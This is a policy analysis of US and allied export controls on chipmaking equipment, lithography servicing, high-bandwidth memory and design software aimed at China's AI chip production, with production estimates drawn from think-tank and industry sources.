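# Controlling chipmaking equipment, memory and design software in AI export policy

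## How the US controls work and why analysts look past the finished chip

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these rules cover finished AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Others cover what a country needs to make such chips itself: design software, chipmaking machines and their parts, and a special kind of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers both sets of rules.

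Several analysts in Washington think the upstream rules matter more in the long run than the chip rules, which get most of the headlines. Their argument is based on how chips are made.

### From design file to finished chip

The supply chain for advanced chips has more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Export policy depends on a few of those steps.

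Chipmaking starts with design. A modern chip can hold tens of billions of transistors per square inch, too many to place by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the EDA market. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022) that all three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though Siemens of Germany owns Mentor. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and have other companies manufacture them. In China, Huawei designs a rival line called Ascend.

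The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that turns silicon wafers into chips. Fabs differ by "node", a generation of manufacturing with a label such as 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer nodes. Each new node roughly doubles transistor density and makes computing cheaper. Khan estimated that a country shut out of 16 nm and newer nodes would have to use chips five times as costly as 5 nm ones, or thirteen times as costly if it were also shut out of 28 nm. When Khan wrote, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States ran leading-edge fabs. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC, China's most advanced processor maker, makes Huawei's.

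Fabs make chips mostly with machines bought from other companies. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Dutch and Japanese firms supply the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them, implant ions and inspect the result, and American and Japanese firms are strongest in these. Fabs also need photomasks (stencils that carry the pattern) and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), which come mainly from Japan, the United States and South Korea.

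An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The last big step in production is advanced packaging, in which a plant mounts the processor and memory close together on one base, usually with TSMC's CoWoS method.

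Khan argued that the United States and a few allies hold the advantage at nearly every step of the chip supply chain. In January 2021, China's fabs had only just reached 14 nm. They have since reached 7 nm, so the situation has changed slightly, but the leading suppliers have hardly changed.

### The legal tools

US export controls usually work through licences rather than outright bans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts an item on a list, requires a licence to ship it to certain places, and announces how it will judge applications. Its October 2022 rule set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant can show why it should grant one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Allen called this a licence requirement in law but a ban in practice. The rule made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to plants in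 China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS reviews those applications case by case.

BIS usually sets a performance threshold, such as a limit on a chip's processing speed, to determine which items need a licence. The type of control determines which buyers are covered. A country-wide control covers every buyer in China, and BIS uses it for machines that are useful only for advanced chips. Many other machines work equally well for old and new nodes, so a country-wide control on them would also stop sales to makers of ordinary chips. For these machines, BIS relies on end-use and end-user controls, which require a licence only if the machine will help make advanced chips or if the buyer is an organisation of concern. These controls are weak because they depend on the seller knowing what the buyer is doing. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC,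 Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used networks of shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment and components.

The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence. It covers only the parts of a company that BIS has named, and BIS can be slow to name them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that CXMT, the firm leading China's effort to make its own HBM, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could therefore buy American equipment.

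Much of the supply chain lies outside the United States, so Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, because TSMC's fabs in Taiwan ran on American machines. The version that BIS adopted in December 2024 is much broader. If a chipmaking machine contains even one chip made with American equipment, US controls may apply to the whole machine. Allen observed that this could in principle cover a machine that a Chinese firm built entirely from Chinese chips. Nobody in Washington expects Chinese firms to comply, but the rule works on companies in allied countries, which have a great deal to lose. It exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls.

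### Three rule packages, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment. By Allen's account, a processor needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted processors built to work together by the thousand in data centres and excluded those in game consoles.

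The same package also restricted chipmaking equipment according to what a fab makes. The threshold for logic chips (processors) was in practice 16 nm. It was 18 nm for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers for NAND, its long-term storage. BIS also required licences for components that would help China build its own chipmaking machines, and for Americans who help Chinese fabs produce advanced chips, regardless of who made the fabs' machines. It tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. The equipment restrictions took effect the same day, and the chip thresholds followed two weeks later.

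Allen saw this as a change of aim. Washington had traditionally tried to keep American industry two nodes ahead of China's, but now it was trying to push Chinese fabs back below the level they had reached. SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nm only that year, eight years after Intel.

In October 2023 BIS issued two rules on the same day. The chip rule added two criteria for deciding which processors are controlled: total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of silicon area. It also extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries, to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. The equipment rule added more types of machine and applied the restrictions to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also extended controls to Chinese design firms that use American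 EDA tools, apparently to keep them from sending advanced designs to fabs abroad.

The package of 2 December 2024 mostly targeted items upstream of the finished chip. Until then Chinese firms could buy HBM in bulk, even though every advanced AI chip depends on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricted sales of advanced HBM to all of China, with a threshold based on bandwidth per unit of area. It also added controls on machines for making HBM, machines for advanced packaging, and more general-purpose chipmaking machines. Some of these were chosen to hamper multipatterning, a way of making finer features with older lithography equipment. The package included the wider foreign direct product rules and added 140 entries to the Entity List. In the rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS described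 equipment controls as "central" to countering China's push for advanced chip capacity.

### What became of the chip thresholds

Nvidia responded to each threshold with a new product. After the 2022 rule, it sold versions of its A100 and H100 chips in China as the A800 and H800, with the speed of the links between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second but the same processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. The 2023 rule restricted both chips, and Nvidia then released the H20, which had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast HBM3 memory, which made it good for running trained models.

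Smuggling and shell companies were an older problem. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Allen wrote that the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with the chips because front companies bought them.

The second Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 the administration dropped its presumption of denial for H200 export applications and began reviewing them one by one. Under the arrangement, the chips go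 from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, and then to China.

The US cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But few chips reached China at first, and in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, with most of each buyer's allowance restricted to sites outside the mainland.

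By November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter in bulk, while several large internet firms had obtained about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same story reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

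Two days later Washington tightened another part of the chip rules. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers. As of December 2026, a Chinese company may still apply to buy H200s, although Nvidia has stopped sending them, but it will have more trouble renting comparable chips overseas.

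### The argument for going upstream

The case for upstream controls predates these rules. Khan made it in January 2021, starting with how China was spending its chip subsidies. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to fabs and 17% to chip designers, but only 8% went to equipment and materials. China was building fabs that it could equip only with foreign machines. Khan argued that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld those machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and its suppliers would gain some influence over how it used them. Khan added the conditions that the producing countries act together and restrict only items that China could not make itself.

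Khan also wanted the allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. In Khan's view, the upstream control came first and made selective chip controls workable. US policy has gone well beyond this proposal, because the 2022 rule shut commercial buyers out of the best chips too.

Allen's 2022 paper explains why Washington might want to restrict four chokepoints at once: chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment. If Washington blocked only the chips, Nvidia's Chinese customers would buy from Chinese designers, who would gain the scale they had always lacked. So Washington also restricts design software and access to foreign fabs. A determined Chinese firm could still pirate old software and manufacture at home, so Washington has to deny Chinese fabs American machines. China could then try to build the machines itself, so Washington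 has to block the components too. Allen judged the American lead in building chipmaking machines and their parts to be "by far the most durable". Without US components, China's toolmakers would have to reproduce seventy years of accumulated work.

Three years later, Allen (2025) put the ranking more bluntly, telling a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment were the most important the United States had established. He was speaking for himself, as CSIS takes no policy positions. His main example was SMIC, which ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, never received it, and has remained at 7 nm for years. He thought that with such machines, Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's leaders, though a counterfactual like this is hard to confirm.

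In the same testimony, Allen strongly defended chip controls, saying that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. The Chinese executives he quoted also complained about chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". China has this shortage because it can neither buy nor make enough good chips.

In April 2026, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, wrote in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* that chips, including smuggled ones, overheat, degrade or become obsolete and have to be replaced every few years. A chipmaking machine, by contrast, determines what China can produce for years to come. In a hypothetical case, a smuggler brings in 10,000 chips, most of which are scrap after five years. A production line that makes 10,000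 a year for ten years adds 100,000, and can supply replacements as the early ones fail. Egan and Nie were writing in support of the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten equipment controls, but they call both kinds of control vital and want Washington to tighten its chip rules as well.

Equipment controls take effect slowly because machines already in China keep working for years, whereas a chip control can cut supply within weeks. China also anticipated the equipment rules, and Allen reported in 2022 that it was buying machines far faster than market demand could explain. That stockpile is a good reason to want chip controls until the equipment controls take effect.

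Upstream rules have some of the same problems as the chip rules. They also have thresholds, and firms work around them. CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips to fall below the 2022 limits. Governments can also trade the rules away, as Washington did in July 2025 when it dropped new licence requirements on design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Khan had thought chipmaking machines were unlikely to be diverted, because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. But the shell companies that CSIS heard about suggest that a false statement about the end use can be enough to divert them.

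The two kinds of control therefore differ in degree. Fewer firms make the critical machines, and buyers depend on the maker long after delivery. Allen noted in 2022 that American suppliers' engineers often have to be on site all the time to advise and make repairs, so Washington can withhold that support even after the sale.

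## Lithography machines, other chipmaking tools and their servicing

Chinese fabs depend on foreign suppliers most of all for lithography. They make their AI chips with immersion DUV, the most advanced kind of lithography after EUV, and most of the current argument about equipment controls concerns it. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put ASML's share of immersion DUV at 90%.

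### What the two kinds of machine can print

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a factor that chipmakers can lower through engineering, though not below 0.25. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use 193 nm light and hold a layer of purified water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. At the minimum k₁, the formula gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm, so lines can repeat every 72 nm at the theoretical limit and about every 80 nm in practice.

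EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, so it prints much finer lines in one exposure. It is also very hard to produce and steer. A laser has to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce it, and the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses because nearly every material absorbs it. One machine costs between $150 million and $400 million. ASML has never delivered one to China, because the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to deny China access, as CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) recounts.

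Even TSMC's 3 nm process uses EUV on only a handful of critical layers and immersion DUV for most of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A fab without EUV therefore needs to substitute multipatterning only on that handful of layers.

The simplest form of multipatterning splits a dense pattern into two sparser ones, which the fab exposes one after the other so that each fills the other's gaps. A more precise form starts with widely spaced lines. The fab coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood and halves the spacing. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four.

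SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses both double and quadruple patterning. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made with it. The chip's middle wiring layers repeat about every 80 nm, which a single exposure can print. Two finer layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning, and the finest, at 32.5 nm, needs quadruple patterning. With these methods, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV and showed no sign of needing quadruple patterning.

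Each extra round of patterning increases density but takes more machine time and adds another chance to misalign the pattern by a few nanometres. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It also cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%.

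### Which machines China can buy, and how many it has

Government sources told CSIS in 2024 that the country-wide control starts at around the level of ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i. It covers that machine and the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980 series fall below the threshold, and US rules bar them only from named firms and advanced fabs.

Dutch exporters have needed a licence for these older models too since September 2024, but the Dutch government still lets some Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that the buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. This is unsurprising, since ASML describes one version on its product page, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, as suited to advanced nodes and multiple patterning.

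Chinese buyers took about 90 of ASML's 129 immersion machines in 2024, or 70%. They had bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, in his congressional testimony *Protecting the Foundation*.

Counts of the whole Chinese fleet range from about 350 machines to about 1,400, but the lower figure covers only immersion machines. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites an estimate that 343 had been imported by early 2026: about 270 of the NXT:1980i, 28 of the two newest models and 45 older ones. Some may no longer run.

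The 1,400 figure most likely covers everything ASML has installed in China, including measuring machines and "dry" DUV machines, which lack the water layer and print coarser patterns. Of the 374 DUV machines ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, 129 were immersion models. At that ratio, 343 immersion machines would imply a DUV fleet of about 1,000, and measuring machines could plausibly account for the rest. The count of 343 immersion machines is the right one for AI chips.

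### From machines to AI chips

A simple calculation shows how a limit on machines becomes a limit on AI chips:

machines × passes per machine per month ÷ passes per wafer × chips per wafer × yield

This estimate assumes that SMIC reserves ten immersion machines for Huawei's Ascend 910C. An NXT:1980Fi exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, which the American Enterprise Institute converts into a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year per machine, or 200,000 a month. The estimate uses half that rate because fabs lose time to maintenance and changeovers. According to the same paper, a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need double or quadruple patterning. Eighty steps with twelve of them doubled make 92 passes. This overstates the load on immersion machines, since dry machines can print the coarse layers.

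The 910C contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. By the usual geometric formula, a 300 mm wafer holds about 80 such dies, enough for 40 chips. The yield assumed here is 20%, which Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes from a CSIS report on SMIC's 7 nm process.

Ten machines then make a million passes a month, enough for about 10,900 wafers, or 87,000 AI chips. The table shows the output with more passes or a lower yield.

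| Critical layers | Passes per wafer | Wafers a month | Yield | AI chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed twice | 92 | 10,900 | 20% | 87,000 |
| Printed four times | 116 | 8,600 | 20% | 69,000 |
| Printed twice | 92 | 10,900 | 10% | 43,000 |
| Printed four times | 116 | 8,600 | 10% | 34,000 |

Yield matters more than passes here, but the two tend to worsen together, because every added pass can add defects.

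Huawei can also raise its yield by using smaller dies, since yield falls exponentially as dies grow. Its newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose this size to improve yield. If defects are as common as before, the smaller die would raise a 20% yield to about 38%, and a wafer would produce about 27 working chips instead of 8.

On these assumptions, ten machines, or 3% of China's immersion fleet, could supply about a million 910Cs a year. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, mostly with dies that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. The number of scanners therefore probably doesn't limit SMIC today. Most of the fleet prints ordinary chips, and poor yield wastes much of what the rest produces. A ban on new immersion machines would matter mainly when Chinese fabs tried to expand or when the old machines wore out.

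### What SMIC actually produces

SMIC once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, but in December 2024 Allen's paper for CSIS put its output in the low tens of thousands. Later estimates differ. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) estimated capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026) cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China's fabs together produced fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels.

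The difference between capacity and output may explain part of the gap. Other evidence favours the lower end. The bank UBS put China's total capacity at 28 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and Shilov, in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, inferred that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce considerably less. In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

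According to the Nikkei report, China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years. On the assumptions above, that would take about 92 immersion machines, roughly as many as Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 alone. So China may already own enough lithography machines to meet its target.

SMIC is progressing slowly towards 5 nm. The teardown firm TechInsights concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that SMIC's N+3 process remains well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung in feature size. It also concluded, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), that N+3 works for a phone chip but its yields will be too low for the much larger chips in data centres. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm without EUV, but would take longer to develop, cost more and leave less room for error. Density alone also understates how far SMIC is behind.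 In their tests, Huawei's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core did 20% more work on integer calculations with one watt, though some of that difference comes from chip design.

In 2026 China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies do, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by a think tank that supports the controls. Limits on lithography aren't the only cause, because HBM is scarce too, but so wide a gap is hard to explain without the equipment controls.

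### Tools that work for old and new chips

According to CNAS, Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest suppliers in the United States and allied countries, 66% more than in 2022. They spent much of that on deposition, etching and inspection machines. Multipatterning depends heavily on all three, because each time a fab halves the spacing, it must deposit a film and etch it precisely.

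Most of these machines can make 28 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones, so BIS mainly controls them by end use and end user, and a buyer can lie about both. CSIS quotes SemiAnalysis analysts who alleged that SMIC bought such machines for "28nm" production and used them to make 7 nm chips. Wccftech describes a similar route that industry sources reported to CSIS, in which two less prominent Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, then legally bought machines that SMIC needed.

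American officials can rarely verify such a declaration, because inspections in China need permission from state authorities. In December 2024 BIS put more of the burden on sellers by listing eight warning signs they must check for, such as a fab for ordinary chips ordering equipment designed for advanced ones.

Differences between countries' export controls create another gap. The United States bars its firms from selling any tool, however old, to an advanced Chinese fab, while Japan and the Netherlands restrict only certain tools. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers barred to American firms, while their total China revenue grew by half. Ball calls the result the worst of both worlds, because American firms lose the sale and the Chinese fab still gets an equivalent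 machine.

Analysts want country-wide rules because regulators would not have to establish who the buyer is or what it plans to do. McGuire offers two versions. The narrower one would extend controls to all of China for tools that BIS has already identified as chokepoints, including every DUV lithography machine. The wider one would cover any machine that handles 300 mm wafers, the only size that advanced fabs use. Most fabs at 90 nm and below also use that size, so the wider rule would affect production of cheap chips for cars and appliances too. McGuire counts that as a benefit because he also wants to slow China's growth in that market. Fedasiuk and Torres prefer thresholds based on what a lithography machine can do, such as its aperture and how accurately it aligns one layer with another.

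Rules aimed at named firms also need updating as know-how spreads to other firms. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reported that Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

A country-wide ban on complete machines would not cover their components. The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American vacuum pumps, power generators, gas systems and other components. Its allies have no matching rule and generally control only parts specially designed for machines they already bar from all of China. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, so a Chinese firm that loses its American supplier can turn to a Japanese one.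 Ball told Congress that American and allied firms may even sell China some components of EUV machines.

The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless prioritizes controls on complete machines, because assembling a scanner from parts is much slower and harder than buying one. That is sensible for lithography, but component controls are likely to matter sooner for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are further along.

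### Servicing

Unlike controls on sales, controls on servicing could affect the machines already in China. A scanner has to position wafers to within a few nanometres, and even a small drift ruins chips. Engineers regularly recalibrate the scanner, replace parts of the light source, lenses and wafer stage on a schedule, and update the software when the fab changes its process. Chinese fabs handle everyday upkeep themselves but still rely on ASML to calibrate and repair the core modules and to trace difficult faults, as 虎嗅网 explains.

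American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs, both on site and remotely, after Washington restricted such work. Allied governments mostly did not follow. In November 2025 McGuire testified that allied firms still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. He proposed that BIS, which would not need allied consent, declare that the advanced fabs on its Entity List had probably obtained equipment illegally, and then require any firm in the world to get a licence before servicing that equipment. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would also restrict servicing, including remote support, software updates and training.

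CNAS claims that ending ASML's maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet in a year. The evidence for that timing is thin. It comes from one unnamed expert, who said the machines need maintenance by ASML about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the six-month figure but takes it from CNAS, so it is not a second source. McGuire also thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but he gives no date.

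In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who reports thirty years in lithography, argued on 23 November that a service ban would backfire. If ASML stopped servicing their scanners, Chinese firms would be free to maintain about 350 of them themselves and take them apart. They would also gain access to machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that, the writer says, even the fabs cannot see today. A Chinese toolmaker with that data could eventually build the machines that the controls withhold.

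ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has publicly made part of the same argument. 虎嗅网 reports him saying that other technicians would soon take over the repairs, and that China would keep those skills whatever happened to the policy later. He has an interest in saying so, since servicing and upgrades brought in about 28% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. His reported remarks do not cover the machine data, so only the anonymous essay supports that claim.

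These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a fleet of machines can deteriorate for a year or two and then recover. 虎嗅网 itself expects Chinese fabs to keep some machines running with their own engineers, stored parts and outside repair firms, while faults and alignment problems gradually build up. Production of advanced chips would suffer first, because multipatterning tolerates the least drift. Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines, so they would have existing work to build on.

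The closest precedent is American firms' withdrawal, after which SMIC still developed N+3. The comparison is imperfect because Japanese and Dutch firms kept supplying and servicing SMIC, and few companies could replace ASML. CNAS's one-year figure is therefore plausible for the most demanding work but unproven for the fleet as a whole. Washington could also use the threat of withdrawing ASML's engineers effectively only once, because China would need them less after training replacements.

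## High-bandwidth memory and chip design software

A Chinese fab with all the machines it needs still cannot make a competitive AI chip unless someone designs the processor and someone else supplies fast memory for it.

### Why an AI processor needs HBM

An AI processor calculates much faster than it can fetch data. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but reads only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads.

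A language model answering one user falls far short of that. For each new word, the processor must read all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so it would idle more than 99% of the time. Data centres reduce this idle time by serving many users each time the processor reads the weights, but memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, often still limits the speed.

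Ordinary DRAM sits in separate chips on the motherboard and exchanges data with the processor through narrow channels. HBM makers instead stack several DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom of the stack handles traffic with the processor. Because the stack sits beside the processor, they can exchange data over many more parallel channels.

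SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, after developing the technology with AMD, so the leaders have had more than a decade of practice. Practice matters because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work, compared with only 25% if each layer succeeds 84% of the time.

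### Two thresholds in the December 2024 rule

BIS defines the memory it controls by a measure of its own:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

It chose density over plain bandwidth so that a chip designer could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the country-wide control at a density of 2, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. Anything above 2 needs a licence for China, but an exception lets some sellers ship slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, without applying for one. CSIS gives the exception's limit of 3.3 as the density at which the control starts.

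A standard HBM2 stack delivers 256 GB/s from about 92 mm², a density of 2.8 GB/s per mm², so it needs a licence but can qualify for the exception. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², a density of 7.4, so it cannot qualify. These areas are approximate, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted that the areas used in the official calculation were unknown. The uncertainty hardly matters for HBM3, since a stack would have to cover about 250 mm² to get under the ceiling of 3.3. It matters more for HBM2, because the fastest version, at 307 GB/s, has a density almost exactly at the ceiling.

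Officials told CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2 exports only under tight conditions. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the buyer to be the company that designs the finished chip, and the seller to ship straight to the packaging plant. If a Chinese company owns the plant, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the memory stacks in them. The seller must resolve any discrepancy above 1% or report it to BIS. The finished chip must also fall below the thresholds for AI processors, which rules out Huawei's Ascend line.

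The memory control stops applying once HBM is packaged with a processor, and only the limits on finished chips apply after that. That is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20, with its HBM3, after December 2024. This exemption also created a loophole. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove the memory. Because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, SemiAnalysis judged that this trade had ended, but that evidence is indirect.

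Since January 2026, the export rules for finished chips have also taken memory into account. BIS reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case only if the chip's total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s and its processing power is below a separate limit (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200, at 4,800 GB/s, qualifies. A Chinese company can therefore get a licence for HBM3E inside an American processor, while Huawei cannot buy the same memory for its own processors.

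### CXMT, XMC and the machines for making HBM

Allen saw little strategic reason to ban HBM sales while China could buy the machines to make it. BIS had partly dealt with this in the same rule by restricting, for all of China, etching machines that cut the deep, narrow holes for through-silicon vias. It specified holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide so that the rule would not cover machines for older kinds of chips.

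But a company that wants to make HBM also needs a large DRAM business, and CXMT was building one with imported machines. Its capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DigiTimes report that CSIS cites. Allen thinks BIS kept CXMT off the Entity List because equipment makers found its orders too attractive to give up. He also cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government argued forcefully against a listing. Grunewald and Akula likewise blame Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. BIS was reportedly considering a listing in May 2025, but by February 2026 it seemed to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

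The lack of EUV machines handicaps CXMT less than it does SMIC. Micron stayed competitive in most kinds of memory without EUV and did not plan to adopt it until 2025. Through-silicon vias depend mainly on etching and deposition, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers are advancing faster in those areas than in lithography.

BIS did list XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC and Huawei's main partner for making HBM, but made it eligible for a new licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. This lets XMC keep buying some less sensitive equipment as long as it doesn't use the equipment for advanced chips. Allen doubted that XMC would keep to this condition, because it was publicly planning a large HBM plant and could buy machines for ordinary chips, then convert them later. The terms were still stricter than before, when XMC was not on the list.

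### Chinese HBM in 2026

At the start of 2026 CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean firms first produced in 2016. By August it was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. SK Hynix had begun volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, so the gap, measured by dates alone, had fallen from ten years to less than three.

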